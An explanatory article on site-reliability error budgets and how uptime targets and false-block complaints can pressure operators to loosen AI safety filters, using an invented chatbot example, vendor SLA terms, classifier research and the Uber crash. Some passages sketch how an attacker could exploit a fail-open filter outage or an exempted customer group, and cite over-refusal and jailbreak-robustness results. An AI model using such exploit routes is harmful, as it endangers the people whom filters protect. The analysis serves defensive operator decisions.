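# Uptime targets, error budgets and the weakening of AI safety controls

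## Uptime targets, error budgets and incident reviews

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the practice of keeping large online services running by measuring their reliability, setting a numerical target for it, and openly trading it off against other goals, especially the speed of new releases. It began at Google more than two decades ago, and other software companies have since adopted it. Its best-known tool is the error budget. If a company decides that 99.9% of the requests to a service must succeed, its engineers treat the remaining 0.1% as an allowance for the failures that come with changing software.

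The practice bears on AI safety because most safeguards sometimes block, delay or divert a legitimate request, which can look much like a fault to the person who sent it. A safeguard is any measure that a developer uses to keep an AI system from doing or enabling harm, such as a filter, a trained refusal, an approval step or a launch check. Companies have loosened, rolled back or replaced these measures partly because the safeguards interfered with legitimate requests. Uptime was not always the concern; slow responses, false blocks, user complaints and the wish to keep people using a product also played a part. There is no known public record of an AI developer formally spending an error budget to weaken a safeguard. But reliability engineering provides a detailed written account of how software companies decide how much failure to accept, and who may change that limit.

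The standard texts are Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* and its companion workbook. Google published the book in 2016 and completely rewrote it for a second edition in October 2026, but the chapters free online are from the first edition. Their core ideas have held up. *AI in SRE*, a recent Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, still calls objectives and error budgets the industry standard, even as AI writes more of the code.

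### Indicators, objectives and agreements

A service level indicator (SLI) is a measure of how well a service is working. Google's workbook chapter *Implementing SLOs* recommends expressing nearly all SLIs as the number of good events divided by the total number of events. Examples include the share of web requests that succeed and the share that return within 100 milliseconds. Every such indicator runs from 0%, where nothing works, to 100%, where nothing is broken.

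An uptime figure depends on which replies count as good. In the workbook's running example, the engineers of a mobile phone game classify each reply by its status code. Replies with codes in the 500s ("5XX"), which mean that the server failed, count as failures. All others count as successes, even if the player was unhappy with them. Whether a blocked request counts as a failure can therefore depend on which code the engineers gave the block.

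Google mostly measures availability by the share of requests that succeed, not by minutes of uptime. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's 2016 book, explains that a service spread across the globe is nearly always up somewhere, so uptime is a poor measure.

A service level objective (SLO) is the internal target for an indicator over a stated period, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. One indicator can have several objectives. The game's engineers want 90% of requests answered within 450 milliseconds and 99% within 900, because an average would hide the few people who wait ten times longer than everyone else. Companies now set the same kind of target for AI models. *Dashboards & Dragons* (Griffith and Furino, 2025), a talk about the AI platform at the financial-data company Bloomberg, gave two examples: more than 99.9% of calls to a language model return something other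 than a 5XX error code, and over any one day, 99.9% of replies begin within half a second.

A service level agreement (SLA) is a contract with customers that attaches compensation or some other consequence to a missed target. People often confuse agreements with objectives. Google's *Service Level Objectives* suggests asking what happens if the service misses the target. If there is no explicit consequence, the target is almost certainly an objective. Google Search has no agreement with the public, although an outage still reduces Google's advertising revenue and harms its reputation. For its paid office software, the company describes a typical arrangement of a 99.9% quarterly target for customers, a contract with penalties, and a stricter internal target so that engineers notice problems before the service breaches the contract.

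### The error budget in numbers

The error budget is 100% minus the objective. An objective of 99.9% over 30 days, or 43,200 minutes, allows 43.2 minutes of complete outage. If the objective is measured in requests, it allows 1,000 failures per million.

| Objective | Complete outage allowed in 30 days | Failures allowed per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7 hours 12 minutes | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 43.2 minutes | 1,000 |
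| 99.95% | 21.6 minutes | 500 |
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes | 100 |
| 99.999% | 26 seconds | 10 |

A partial failure uses up the error budget in proportion to the share of requests that fail. If traffic is steady and one request in ten fails, a budget of 43.2 minutes of full downtime lasts 432 minutes.

Engineers can also use an error budget to compare different kinds of failure. The phone game has an availability objective of 97%, which allows 109,897 failures on 3.66 million requests in four weeks. A bad release that the team takes four hours to reverse causes 14,066 errors, or 13% of the budget. A dead database server takes 20 hours to restore and causes about 72,000 errors, or 65%. But if servers die once in five years and bad releases happen two or three times a year, the releases cause at least twice as many errors over time, so Google concludes that the team should fix its release process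 first.

Uptime targets and error budgets treat all failed requests as equal. Google acknowledges that a failed sign-up is not the same as a failed background check for new email, but calls the simplification reasonable in many cases. Objectives also rest on other assumptions, among them that requests are independent and that errors are evenly spread. In *When SLOs Attack*, Desai (2020) argues that the usual rules of thumb stop working on real services where these assumptions fail. This is a nuisance for an ordinary web service, but a bigger problem where one wrong answer can do far more damage than a thousand missing ones.

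### Why 100% is the wrong target

Google holds that 100% is the wrong uptime target. It is unreachable, because even redundant components sometimes fail together. Users could not perceive it anyway, since their own phones and networks fail more often than a good server does. Google measured the background error rate of internet providers at between 0.01% and 1%, and users can't distinguish the failures of a server with a lower error rate from those of their provider. Each further improvement in reliability is also expensive, and may cost a hundred times as much as the one before.

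The main argument for an error budget is that it leaves room for change. New releases, security patches and new hardware are the leading cause of outages, so a team that had to keep a perfect record could never update anything. Google wants a service to beat its target only slightly, because a team that beats it by a wide margin could have shipped more features or cut costs.

If revenue is proportional to the number of requests served, a company can calculate what a higher uptime target is worth. Suppose a service earns $1 million and its owners consider raising its availability from 99.9% to 99.99%. The gain of 0.09 percentage points is worth $900, so if the work costs more than that, they should leave the service as it is. Google set a lower target for YouTube, which it bought in 2006, than for its business software, because the site was changing quickly and new features mattered more.

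This reasoning has limits, which Google's own writers acknowledged. *Embracing Risk* briefly notes that in safety-critical systems, the tolerance for risk is typically part of the basic definition of the product or service. At Google, it says, the tolerance tends to be less clearly defined, and engineers have to work it out with the product's owners from business goals. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* also exempts pacemakers and anti-lock brakes from the rule that 100% is the wrong target.

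Even in ordinary web services, stopping some failures matters more than keeping the service available. Google gives the example of a contacts app. Engineers can fix profile pictures that sometimes fail to load while the app keeps running, but taking the whole service down is appropriate if the app shows one user's private contacts to another. Engineers then deliberately use error budget to stop a harm that the success rate would not have measured.

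### How an error budget policy works

Google introduced the error budget to settle an ongoing dispute between product developers and reliability engineers. It judged developers largely on how fast they shipped and reliability engineers on how stable the service was, so developers wanted to release and reliability engineers wanted to hold back. Each side also knew things the other did not, and the outcome tended to depend on who negotiated better. A shared number was supposed to replace this negotiation with a rule. Developers may release while budget remains, and releases slow down or stop once they have used it up.

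The first step is to set the target. Google recommends that one person own it, with the power to trade features against reliability. This is usually the product manager, or the chief technology officer in a small company. The owner needs agreement from three groups. Product managers must agree that anything below the target is bad enough to spend engineering time on. Developers must agree to reduce risk when the error budget runs out. The team that runs the service must agree that it can meet the target without burning out.

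Monitoring software, which Google describes as a neutral third party, then tracks how much of the error budget has been used. The workbook favours a rolling four-week window because users still remember a late-month outage when the next month begins.

Google's *Alerting on SLOs* recommends basing alerts on the burn rate, which is the current error rate divided by the rate that would use up the error budget exactly at the end of the period. It warns that if alerts were sent whenever more than 0.1% of requests had failed over the last ten minutes, an engineer with a 99.9% objective could get 144 alerts a day, ignore them all and still meet the objective. With that objective over 30 days, an error rate of 0.1% is a burn rate of 1. An error rate of 1% is a burn rate of 10 and uses up the budget in three days, while a total outage is a burn rate of 1,000 and uses it up in 43 minutes. As starting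 values, Google suggests paging an engineer immediately when a service has used 2% of its budget in an hour (equivalent to about 52 seconds of total outage) or 5% in six hours, and filing a ticket for the next working day when it has used 10% in three days.

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) is a sample policy written for Google's workbook. If a service has exceeded its error budget for the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases until the service is back within its objective, except for security fixes and "P0" issues, the bugs so urgent that everyone drops other work. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* similarly exempts urgent security fixes and repairs to whatever is causing the errors. Neither text covers safeguards on AI models, so a company that borrowed the policy would have to decide whether tightening a filter counts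 as a security fix, which can go out during a freeze, or as an ordinary change, which has to wait.

The freeze applies to releases, so developers can keep writing code. What they work on depends on why the service exceeded its error budget. If the cause was their own bug or a mistake in procedure, they must work on reliability. They may continue with features if the cause was a company-wide network problem, or another team's service when that team has already frozen its own releases. The chief technology officer settles disagreements about the calculation or the remedy.

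In practice, a full freeze seems to be the most drastic form of the method. Google Cloud (2018) described it as the canonical response to a run of bad releases, but said it can also be seen as a last resort, an admission that earlier repairs had not worked. Teams can slow their releases or reverse some of them before the budget runs out. Google expects developers to do much of this unprompted, because they do not want to block their own next launch. It says in parentheses that the arrangement works only if the reliability team has the authority to stop a launch, a condition that probably deserves more prominence.

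A team can also loosen the objective, which immediately enlarges the error budget without any repair. Google openly allows this. The decision table in its workbook recommends a looser objective when a service keeps missing its target but its customers are happy anyway, because the target was stricter than anyone needed. The main safeguard against abuse is documentation. The document that sets an objective should name its authors, reviewers and approvers, explain the choice of number and give the date of the next review, so that a weakened target can be traced to the people responsible.

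### GitLab's version

GitLab, which runs a software development platform, publishes its error budget rules in its staff handbook. *Engineering Error Budgets* sets a target of 99.95% availability over 28 days, which leaves a budget of 20.16 minutes of unavailability. Web requests that end in a 500 error, background jobs that crash, and requests that take too long all count against this budget. Every product group gets the same budget, whatever its size or the complexity of its features.

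The consequences are milder than in Thurgood's model, and no freeze is automatic. GitLab circulates a spending report on the 4th of each month. A group that has spent more than 20 minutes commits to prioritizing reliability improvements over feature development. After three consecutive months of overspending, it may face further restrictions on feature work.

GitLab also allows formal exceptions, including for a significant business goal that temporarily takes priority, provided that the platform's overall reliability does not suffer. The group must describe the problem and give a date for revisiting the exception. A director of product or someone more senior, who is accountable for the business need, and a senior manager of infrastructure or above, who is accountable for the platform, must both approve it. The handbook lists one such case, a group working on the platform's long-term capacity.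 Its target is 99.79%, which gives it an error budget of about 85 minutes per 28 days, more than four times the usual amount. The exception is due for review on 30 April 2026, or sooner if the group's share of traffic passes 5%.

### Incident reviews and rollback

Budgets put a size on failures. To find out why they happened, engineers write an incident review, or postmortem: an account of what failed, what the effects were, what people did about it, why it happened and what will change. Google's *Postmortem Culture* lists common triggers, and Google advises teams to settle theirs before anything goes wrong:

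- downtime or degradation that users can see, past a set threshold
- any loss of data
- an engineer on call having to step in, for example to reverse a release
- a repair that took too long
- a monitoring failure, which usually means that a person found the problem before the software did

Anyone with a stake in the service can also ask for a review. Thurgood's policy requires one when a single incident uses more than 20% of the four-week error budget, with at least one top-priority action to address the root cause. For a service with a million requests in four weeks and a 99.9% target, that means any incident with more than 200 failures. These triggers mostly concern the health of the service. A chatbot that gave dangerous advice quickly and without returning errors would probably set off none of them, unless somebody had defined "degradation" broadly or asked for a review.

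Google insists that incident reviews avoid blame. The writer assumes that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, and looks for what made the mistake easy to make. Google insists on this because people who expect punishment hide problems, which then recur. The custom came from healthcare and aviation electronics, where mistakes can kill. At a 2014 Google staff meeting, an audience of thousands applauded an engineer who had immediately reversed a release that took down a critical service for four minutes. The engineer also received two bonuses from colleagues.

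A rollback returns a system to its previous version after a change causes trouble. Google's rule is to roll back first and find the cause afterwards. To explain why, Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, described a developer writing a quick fix while a manager hovers at the desk and another thousand users see errors every minute. Mistakes are almost inevitable under that pressure, and the hurried patch may fail or make things worse, whereas the old version was working before the change. Hilton added that nobody at Google treats a rollback request as an attack on the team that wrote the code, and that a reasonable suspicion is enough to justify one.

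Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* advises engineers to get the service working as well as it can before looking for the cause, just as pilots are taught to fly the airplane before troubleshooting. Engineers should save logs for the later investigation, and in an emergency they can switch off subsystems to lighten the load. A related rule in the collection of best practices, written about faulty configuration data, is to fail in a way that "preserves function", even if the result is "overly permissive". Both rules favor keeping the service running, but the troubleshooting chapter also advises that freezing the system can be better if a bug may be corrupting data beyond recovery. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* draws on a fifteen-minute YouTube outage in 2016 to advise that the risk of an emergency measure should match the severity of the outage.

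Rollback has recently become more complicated because AI tools can produce dozens of changes in quick succession, so returning to last week's version can also remove a security patch added since then. Papapanagiotou and colleagues therefore recommend switching off only the faulty part or having AI write a targeted repair. Such a repair is close to the roll-forward that Hilton warned against, but faster. Incident reviews also have limits. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) discusses major outages in which no single component failed, and its new chapter on safety engineering is about anticipating such incidents before there is anything to review.

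### Terms for what safeguards get wrong

A refusal is a reply in which an AI model declines a request, such as one for a nerve agent recipe. Over-refusal means declining or blocking requests that a well-judged system would have answered, as when a nurse asks for the maximum safe dose of a common painkiller and gets a helpline number instead.

Many developers add a classifier, a smaller automated system that judges whether to block a request, an output or an action. A classifier might score each incoming message for weapons content and block any that score above a threshold. A false positive is a harmless request or action that a safeguard blocks, such as a novelist's question about how a fictional detective would recognise a poisoning. A false negative is a harmful one that it lets through, such as a request for the poison disguised as chemistry homework. A success-rate indicator would record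 the answer to that request as a success. A system with a fallback sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. For example, if the classifier flags a question about virus genetics, an older model answers it.

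## A worked example: a safety filter in a service with a 99.9% target

In this invented example, a company runs a chatbot that receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful. A classifier checks every request before the model sees it. It catches 95 of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.2% of the harmless ones, or about 20,000. For simplicity, the model answers every request the classifier lets through. The service has a 99.9% target, so its daily error budget is 10,000 failed requests.

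If the company counts every block as a failure, the filter uses twice the daily error budget even if no server fails. Under a policy like Thurgood's, the team would have to stop releasing features. The quickest remedy is to raise the threshold so that the filter blocks only the requests it scores as most dangerous. Suppose this cuts the false-block rate to 0.05% and the number of catches to 80.

| | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
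|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked | about 20,000 | about 5,000 |
| Harmful requests caught | 95 | 80 |
| Harmful requests answered | 5 | 20 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Success rate on the dashboard | 99.80% | 99.95% |
| Daily error budget used by blocks | 201% | 51% |

The dashboard now shows about 15,000 fewer failures, and the team can release again. The chatbot also answers four times as many harmful requests as before, but no figure on the dashboard has worsened. The indicator counts the 15 extra harmful answers as successes because the server returned a reply.

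### Why nearly all the blocks are mistakes

A filter that catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks only 0.2% of harmless ones sounds accurate, yet only about one in 212 of its blocks is correct. The reason is the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful, which here is one in 100,000. If *p* is the base rate, *c* the share of harmful requests caught and *f* the share of harmless requests blocked, then:

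```
share of blocks that are correct = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)
                                 = 0.0000095 / (0.0000095 + 0.00199998)
                                 ≈ 0.5%
```

For half of its blocks to be correct at the same catch rate, the filter could wrongly block only about 95 harmless requests a day, or one in 105,000. It now wrongly blocks about 210 times as many.

If 1% of requests were harmful, the same filter would catch 95,000 of them and wrongly block 19,800 harmless ones, so 83% of its blocks would be correct. But if the indicator counted every block as a failure, the filter would use up the daily error budget more than eleven times over, mostly through correct blocks. Such an indicator gets worse when more people attack the service.

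The low share of correct blocks can also mislead the company's own engineers. The filter may be preventing 95 harmful answers a day, but an engineer who reads a random sample of 200 blocked requests will probably find at most one harmful request, and could reasonably conclude that the filter is broken.

### Which errors people notice

Users notice immediately when the filter blocks a harmless request. They may complain or cancel their subscription, and the server logs record the block. But someone who gets an answer to a harmful request has what they wanted and no reason to report it. Any harm comes later, often to someone who never learns that a chatbot was involved.

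Google recommends checking an objective by comparing the number of support tickets each day with the error budget lost that day. In its example, one day had 40 tickets and no loss of budget, which suggests that users had a problem the indicator did not measure. A team could discover uncounted false blocks this way, but not harm that the filter missed, because few people would file a ticket about it.

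Random checks are not much better. At the higher threshold, the nearly 10 million answered requests include only 20 harmful ones, so a reviewer would have to read about 500,000 to find one. Test prompts work better. Google's workbook suggests measuring a data pipeline's correctness by feeding it inputs with known results. The chatbot's operator could similarly send 1,000 known harmful prompts through the filter every day, and would see the misses rise from about 50 to about 200 when the threshold was raised. Google adds that test data must be representative of real data, which is difficult here because attackers try to write prompts unlike the ones a filter already recognizes.

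Even if the operator could count every missed request, adding them to the same error budget would achieve little. Twenty misses would use only 0.2% of the daily allowance, because every failure counts equally. Raising the threshold avoids 15,000 false blocks but lets through 15 more harmful answers, so it is an improvement only if one harmful answer is less than 1,000 times as bad as one false block. That is plausible for a filter against insults but not for one against weapons instructions. Separate budgets for the two errors would at least make the operator state how many false blocks it would accept to prevent one harmful answer.

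### When the filter itself fails

Besides making mistakes while working normally, the filter can crash or become slow. If it fails closed, nobody gets an answer while it is down. That makes it what Google calls a critical dependency, a component whose unavailability makes the whole service unavailable. Google's rule is that such a component should be at least as reliable as whatever depends on it.

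The filter has to be more reliable than the 99.9% target. If the model and the filter each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, both work 99.8% of the time (0.999 × 0.999), which leaves about 20,000 failed requests a day, twice the error budget. A second, equally reliable filter that checks the model's output would lower availability to 99.7%. For the model and one filter to reach 99.9% together with equal reliability, each would have to work about 99.95% of the time.

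These figures assume that the model and filter fail independently, but Google warns that independence is almost never complete. If the two share a data center and tend to fail together, their combined availability is between 99.8% and 99.9%. For backup copies, assuming independence is too optimistic. In theory, two copies of a 99.9% filter should both be down only 0.0001% of the time, but a faulty update could disable both at once.

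If the filter fails open, the service stays at about 99.9%, and some 10,000 requests a day reach the model unchecked. At the average rate, one of those would be harmful every ten days. Raising the threshold lets through 15 more harmful requests every day, so by this calculation failing open is far less dangerous.

The comparison holds only if outages and attacks coincide by chance. If the 43 minutes of outage permitted each month come all at once, 300,000 consecutive requests go unchecked. Someone who repeatedly sends a prompt that the filter normally blocks will notice when it gets through, and can then send the other prompts they had saved for an outage. They might also be able to cause the outage by flooding the filter with long requests.

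Standard monitoring would probably miss a filter that had failed open, meaning that it had stopped checking requests but still let them through. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes an incident on 29 May 2026 in which a service that distributes requests for Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models, had memory problems. Customers had intermittent server errors and slow replies for more than seven hours. Microsoft's monitoring detected a drop in the share of successful calls. A filter that failed open would cause no such drop, and might even raise the success rate.

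A fallback adds another dependency. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* says that a customer whose fallback model is overloaded gets the original refusal, so it advises customers to reserve enough capacity. Fallbacks also take time. When the classifier declines a request before any output, the wait for the first words of the reply includes the time spent on the declined attempt.

### The operator's options

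Raising the threshold and failing open both protect the success rate by letting more requests through. A third option is to check requests after delivery. The user gets the answer without delay while the classifier runs in the background, so false blocks and filter outages don't affect the service. The operator can still close the accounts of people who misuse it. But all 100 harmful requests get an answer, and a single answer containing a weapons recipe may be enough to enable harm. The false positives also remain, and if employees spent one minute on each of the 20,000 daily flags, the company would need about 42 people working eight-hour days.

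The operator could also exempt some customers. False blocks are rarely spread evenly among customers. Anthropic warns that useful work in biology, cybersecurity and machine learning can trigger its classifiers. Suppose that biologists send 1% of the chatbot's requests and receive half of the false blocks. One in ten of their requests then fails, compared with one in a thousand for everyone else. Exempting biologists would halve the false blocks, but it would also open the route that someone trying to make a pathogen would look for first, perhaps with a stolen account.

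Reliability practice makes it easy to justify exempting some customers from the filter. Google suggests setting different objectives for different customers, such as 99.99% for those who pay for a premium service and 99.9% for those who use it free. The 99.99% objective allows one failure in 10,000 requests, but the filter in this invented example wrongly blocks 20, so premium customers would have the strongest case for switching it off.

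A better classifier could reduce false blocks without missing more harmful requests, but it takes time to build and may cost more to run. The quickest and cheapest option is to leave the filter alone and change the indicator so that blocks no longer count as failures.

### Do refusals count as failures?

The largest AI vendors mostly do not count blocked requests as errors, at least in public. Status codes in the 200s mean success, those in the 400s mean a problem with the request, and those in the 500s mean a server failure. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023), which covers Amazon's service for running AI models, defines an error as any request that returns a 500 code. Customers can claim a 10% credit when monthly uptime falls below 99.9%.

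Google's terms are looser. Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, last changed in June 2026, promises 99.5% uptime for most models. Errors count as downtime only if they return codes in the 500s and exceed 5% of valid requests for at least five consecutive minutes. The invented filter's false blocks would not normally count, even if every one returned a 500 code, because they make up only 0.2% of requests.

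Microsoft (2025) promised 99.9% for the models on its Azure AI Foundry platform. Its agreement defines an error code as an indication that an operation has failed, "such as" a code in the 500s, which gives a customer some room to argue that a block is a failure. That argument would be hard to win, because the agreement excludes problems caused by faulty input or by use that conflicts with Microsoft's guidance. Microsoft's *How to read a service-level agreement (SLA)* warns customers that under a narrow definition of downtime, a service can have problems that affect their users without breaching the agreement.

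Anthropic is the clearest about refusals. When one of its classifiers declines a request, the customer gets code 200 and a field giving "refusal" as the reason the reply ended. Anthropic calls this "a normal response, not an error". It also lists 400 codes for inputs that fail validation, and ordinary text when the model itself declines. None of these is a server error. Anthropic also makes little uptime commitment that a refusal could breach. Its *Service tiers* describes standard availability as best effort, and the company no longer sells the tier that targeted 99.5%.

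OpenAI's position is less clear. Its *Fast mode for API Customers* offers a 99.9% uptime agreement to customers who pay extra for speed and, for some models, a commitment on how quickly text appears. The matching developer guide, *Fast mode*, says eligible business customers may receive credits for missed latency targets but does not mention refusals.

The public status pages also focus on outages. On 26 August 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported 99.46% uptime for its developer service over the previous 90 days. Its page has categories for degraded performance, partial outages, major outages and maintenance. OpenAI notes that its availability figures combine all customer tiers, models and types of error, so a filter that caused problems for one group of customers would be hard to see in those figures even if the requests it blocked counted against availability.

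The invented example assumes that blocks use up an error budget, which does not match these published terms. A vendor could still count refusals in its internal objectives, which are rarely public. But the documented pressure from false blocks has to come mainly from complaints, lost customers and lost sales. Uptime and latency targets matter more when the filter breaks or slows down, because an outage that returns a 500 code does count under these terms.

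Some of the commercial pressure is direct. When a refusal arrives before any output, Anthropic charges for it if it is a biology refusal but not if it is a cybersecurity refusal. Anthropic says it bills in the categories where it has measured few false positives, to discourage people from probing its safeguards at scale. In the unbilled categories, each of these refusals costs Anthropic the revenue from that request unless the customer retries it on another model.

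Customers may also count refusals as failures in their own products, since they choose their own status codes. GitLab's *AI Gateway* (2025) is an incident report about a service that passes requests to AI models hosted by Google. When Google's service was too busy, it returned a code in the 400s, which GitLab's gateway reported to its users as one in the 500s. These errors counted against GitLab's error budget, and the gateway missed its objective after GitLab tightened it. If a company treated refusals the same way, its measured reliability would fall whenever its supplier tightened a filter, and it could cite that figure in a complaint to the supplier.

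### An agreement that covers both errors

Contracts can also cover a filter's mistakes. For its business email service, Microsoft makes separate commitments on viruses, spam and false positives. A customer can claim a credit of 25% of the monthly fee if a known virus gets through and causes an infection. Customers can also claim credits if the filter catches less than 99% of spam on more than a quarter of the days in a month, or if it wrongly identifies more than one in 250,000 emails as spam. The credit for false positives rises to 50% if the rate is above one in 10,000, and to the whole monthly fee if it is above one in 100.

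On the chatbot's traffic, the strictest of these limits would allow 40 false blocks a day. The invented filter makes 20,000, or one in 500, so its provider would owe the 50% credit at either threshold. The terms are generous to Microsoft, though. Legitimate mail that lands in the junk folder does not count as a false positive, and Microsoft estimates the error rates itself from evidence the customer supplies.

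Email filtering is an easier case because both kinds of error harm the recipient, who either misses a genuine message or gets a virus, and so has a reason to report the mistake. A chatbot user who gets help with a crime has no such reason to report that the filter failed.

### Can better classifiers reduce both errors?

Researchers often measure over-refusal with prompts that sound dangerous but are safe to answer. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used language models to generate 80,000 of these, along with a smaller set of toxic prompts, and tested more than two dozen models. The models that refused the most toxic prompts also tended to refuse the most harmless ones. The rank correlation between the two refusal rates was about 0.88, where 1 would mean that both ranked the models in the same order.

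This result comes from an earlier generation of models. The correlation across models may exist only because most developers had found no better method than making their models more cautious overall, so a single developer might still be able to improve on both measures. The prompts are also deliberately borderline, so a model's refusal rate on them is a poor guide to how often it refuses ordinary requests.

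To estimate a filter's false positive rate, developers count refusals in real traffic. When harmful requests are as rare as in the invented example, nearly all blocks are mistakes, so the share of traffic the filter blocks is almost the same as its false positive rate. Anthropic has published such figures for its Constitutional Classifiers. To build these classifiers, its researchers write a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, have a language model generate training examples from it, and train the classifiers on the examples to screen requests and replies.

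Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that an early version of their safety filter withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that reliably defeats the safeguards. However, it refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In automated tests of an improved version, the success rate of jailbreak attempts fell from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals in real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computation.

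Cunningham and colleagues (2026) reduced refusals to 0.05% of real traffic in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A lightweight classifier screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a second classifier, which uses more computation and looks at the request and the reply together. The first classifier can be oversensitive without annoying users, because its false alarms only use extra computation. This arrangement needed about one-fortieth of the computation required to run the second type of classifier on all traffic, and it gave strong protection against universal jailbreaks in 1,700 hours of attacks.

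On 10 million requests a day, this is the difference between 38,000 extra refusals and 5,000. The 2026 system blocks about as much as the invented filter does at its higher threshold, apparently without the loss in protection. This is good evidence that the trade-off is not fixed. But the two papers tested protection in different ways, and we can't tell from hours of failed attacks what share of real harmful requests a classifier catches. A better classifier still has a threshold, and its operator can use the improvement to block fewer harmless requests, catch more harmful ones, or do some of each.

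A filter can also learn from mistakes after release. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) leaves an existing classifier unchanged and adds a memory of written rules, which a language model derives from errors that users report. The system relies on a general rule only once enough cases have supported it. It uses a cautious lower estimate of the rule's accuracy, so one success counts for little. If that estimate were the 5th percentile of its probability distribution, a rule with one success and no failures would score 0.22, and one with 20 successes and no failures would score 0.87. Operators can set separate thresholds for rules that allow requests and rules that refuse them, so they can require more evidence to loosen the filter than to tighten it.

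LiSA made better decisions than the unchanged classifier in simulations on three sets of test cases, and it remained robust when 20% of the reports were wrong. Kim and colleagues designed it for AI agents that handle private data, where a user may well report a leak, and their simulated reports could concern either kind of error. A public chatbot, however, would receive many more reports about false blocks than about harmful answers, so a filter that learned from them would tend to become more permissive, even if every report were accurate.

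## Uber, 2018: emergency braking held back to avoid false alarms

Engineers had to choose between false alarms and missed dangers well before chatbots existed. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but the car never braked hard, partly because Uber had delayed and limited its emergency braking. Uber feared that the software would brake violently for dangers that did not exist.

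The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash for 20 months. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and its public case files explain the design in unusual detail. They document pressure to avoid false alarms. Employees also told reporters that managers wanted a smoother ride for a demonstration, but that evidence is weaker.

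### What the car detected

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. The system had radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", then predicted the object's path from its class and earlier positions.

Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It therefore kept treating Herzberg as a new object, and often as a stationary one, while she walked steadily toward the car's lane. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had continuously tracked that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. The NTSB timeline shows how little time remained when the software recognized the danger:

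| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Prediction or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
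| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's path; too late to steer around it; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 | | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The slight loss of speed before the alert had nothing to do with Herzberg. The car was slowing for a planned right turn.

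### The limits on emergency braking

Uber defined an emergency as any situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. When the software detected one, it began "action suppression". It withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when suppression began. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said it introduced the delay because false alarms could cause "unnecessary extreme maneuvers".

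If the danger remained after one second, the car braked up to the two limits, but only if that would prevent the collision. If it would not, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

An early KQED account quoted the NTSB's preliminary report, which said that, according to Uber, emergency braking was "not enabled" under computer control, to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior". The final report describes a more complex system, which delayed and capped emergency braking, and withheld it when the car could no longer avoid a collision.

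The delay took up one second of the last 1.2, but removing it alone would not have slowed the car much more before impact. At Uber's jerk limit of 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 0.71 g. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had braked within Uber's limits for the full 1.2 seconds, it would still have hit Herzberg at a little over 30 mph. With the higher jerk limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been in the low 20s mph. The software lost far more time by failing to predict her path during the preceding four seconds.

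Uber had also disabled Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its driving system was in control. Both companies told the NTSB that this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brakes had no mechanism for resolving conflicting commands.

Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an obvious interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a moving dummy, and the car avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

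### The case for holding back the brakes

Needless hard braking is dangerous because the driver behind may not stop in time. In a November 2017 internal email quoted by Business Insider, Uber engineers argued that emergency maneuvers were risky if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention. They thought it better to suppress such maneuvers and rely on the operator, who they believed would already have reacted to any real threat.

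Uber's crash records give this argument some support. Its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, and another vehicle rear-ended the test car in 25 of them. But the NTSB did not say how many of these followed a false alarm, so the records cannot show how much risk the suppression avoided.

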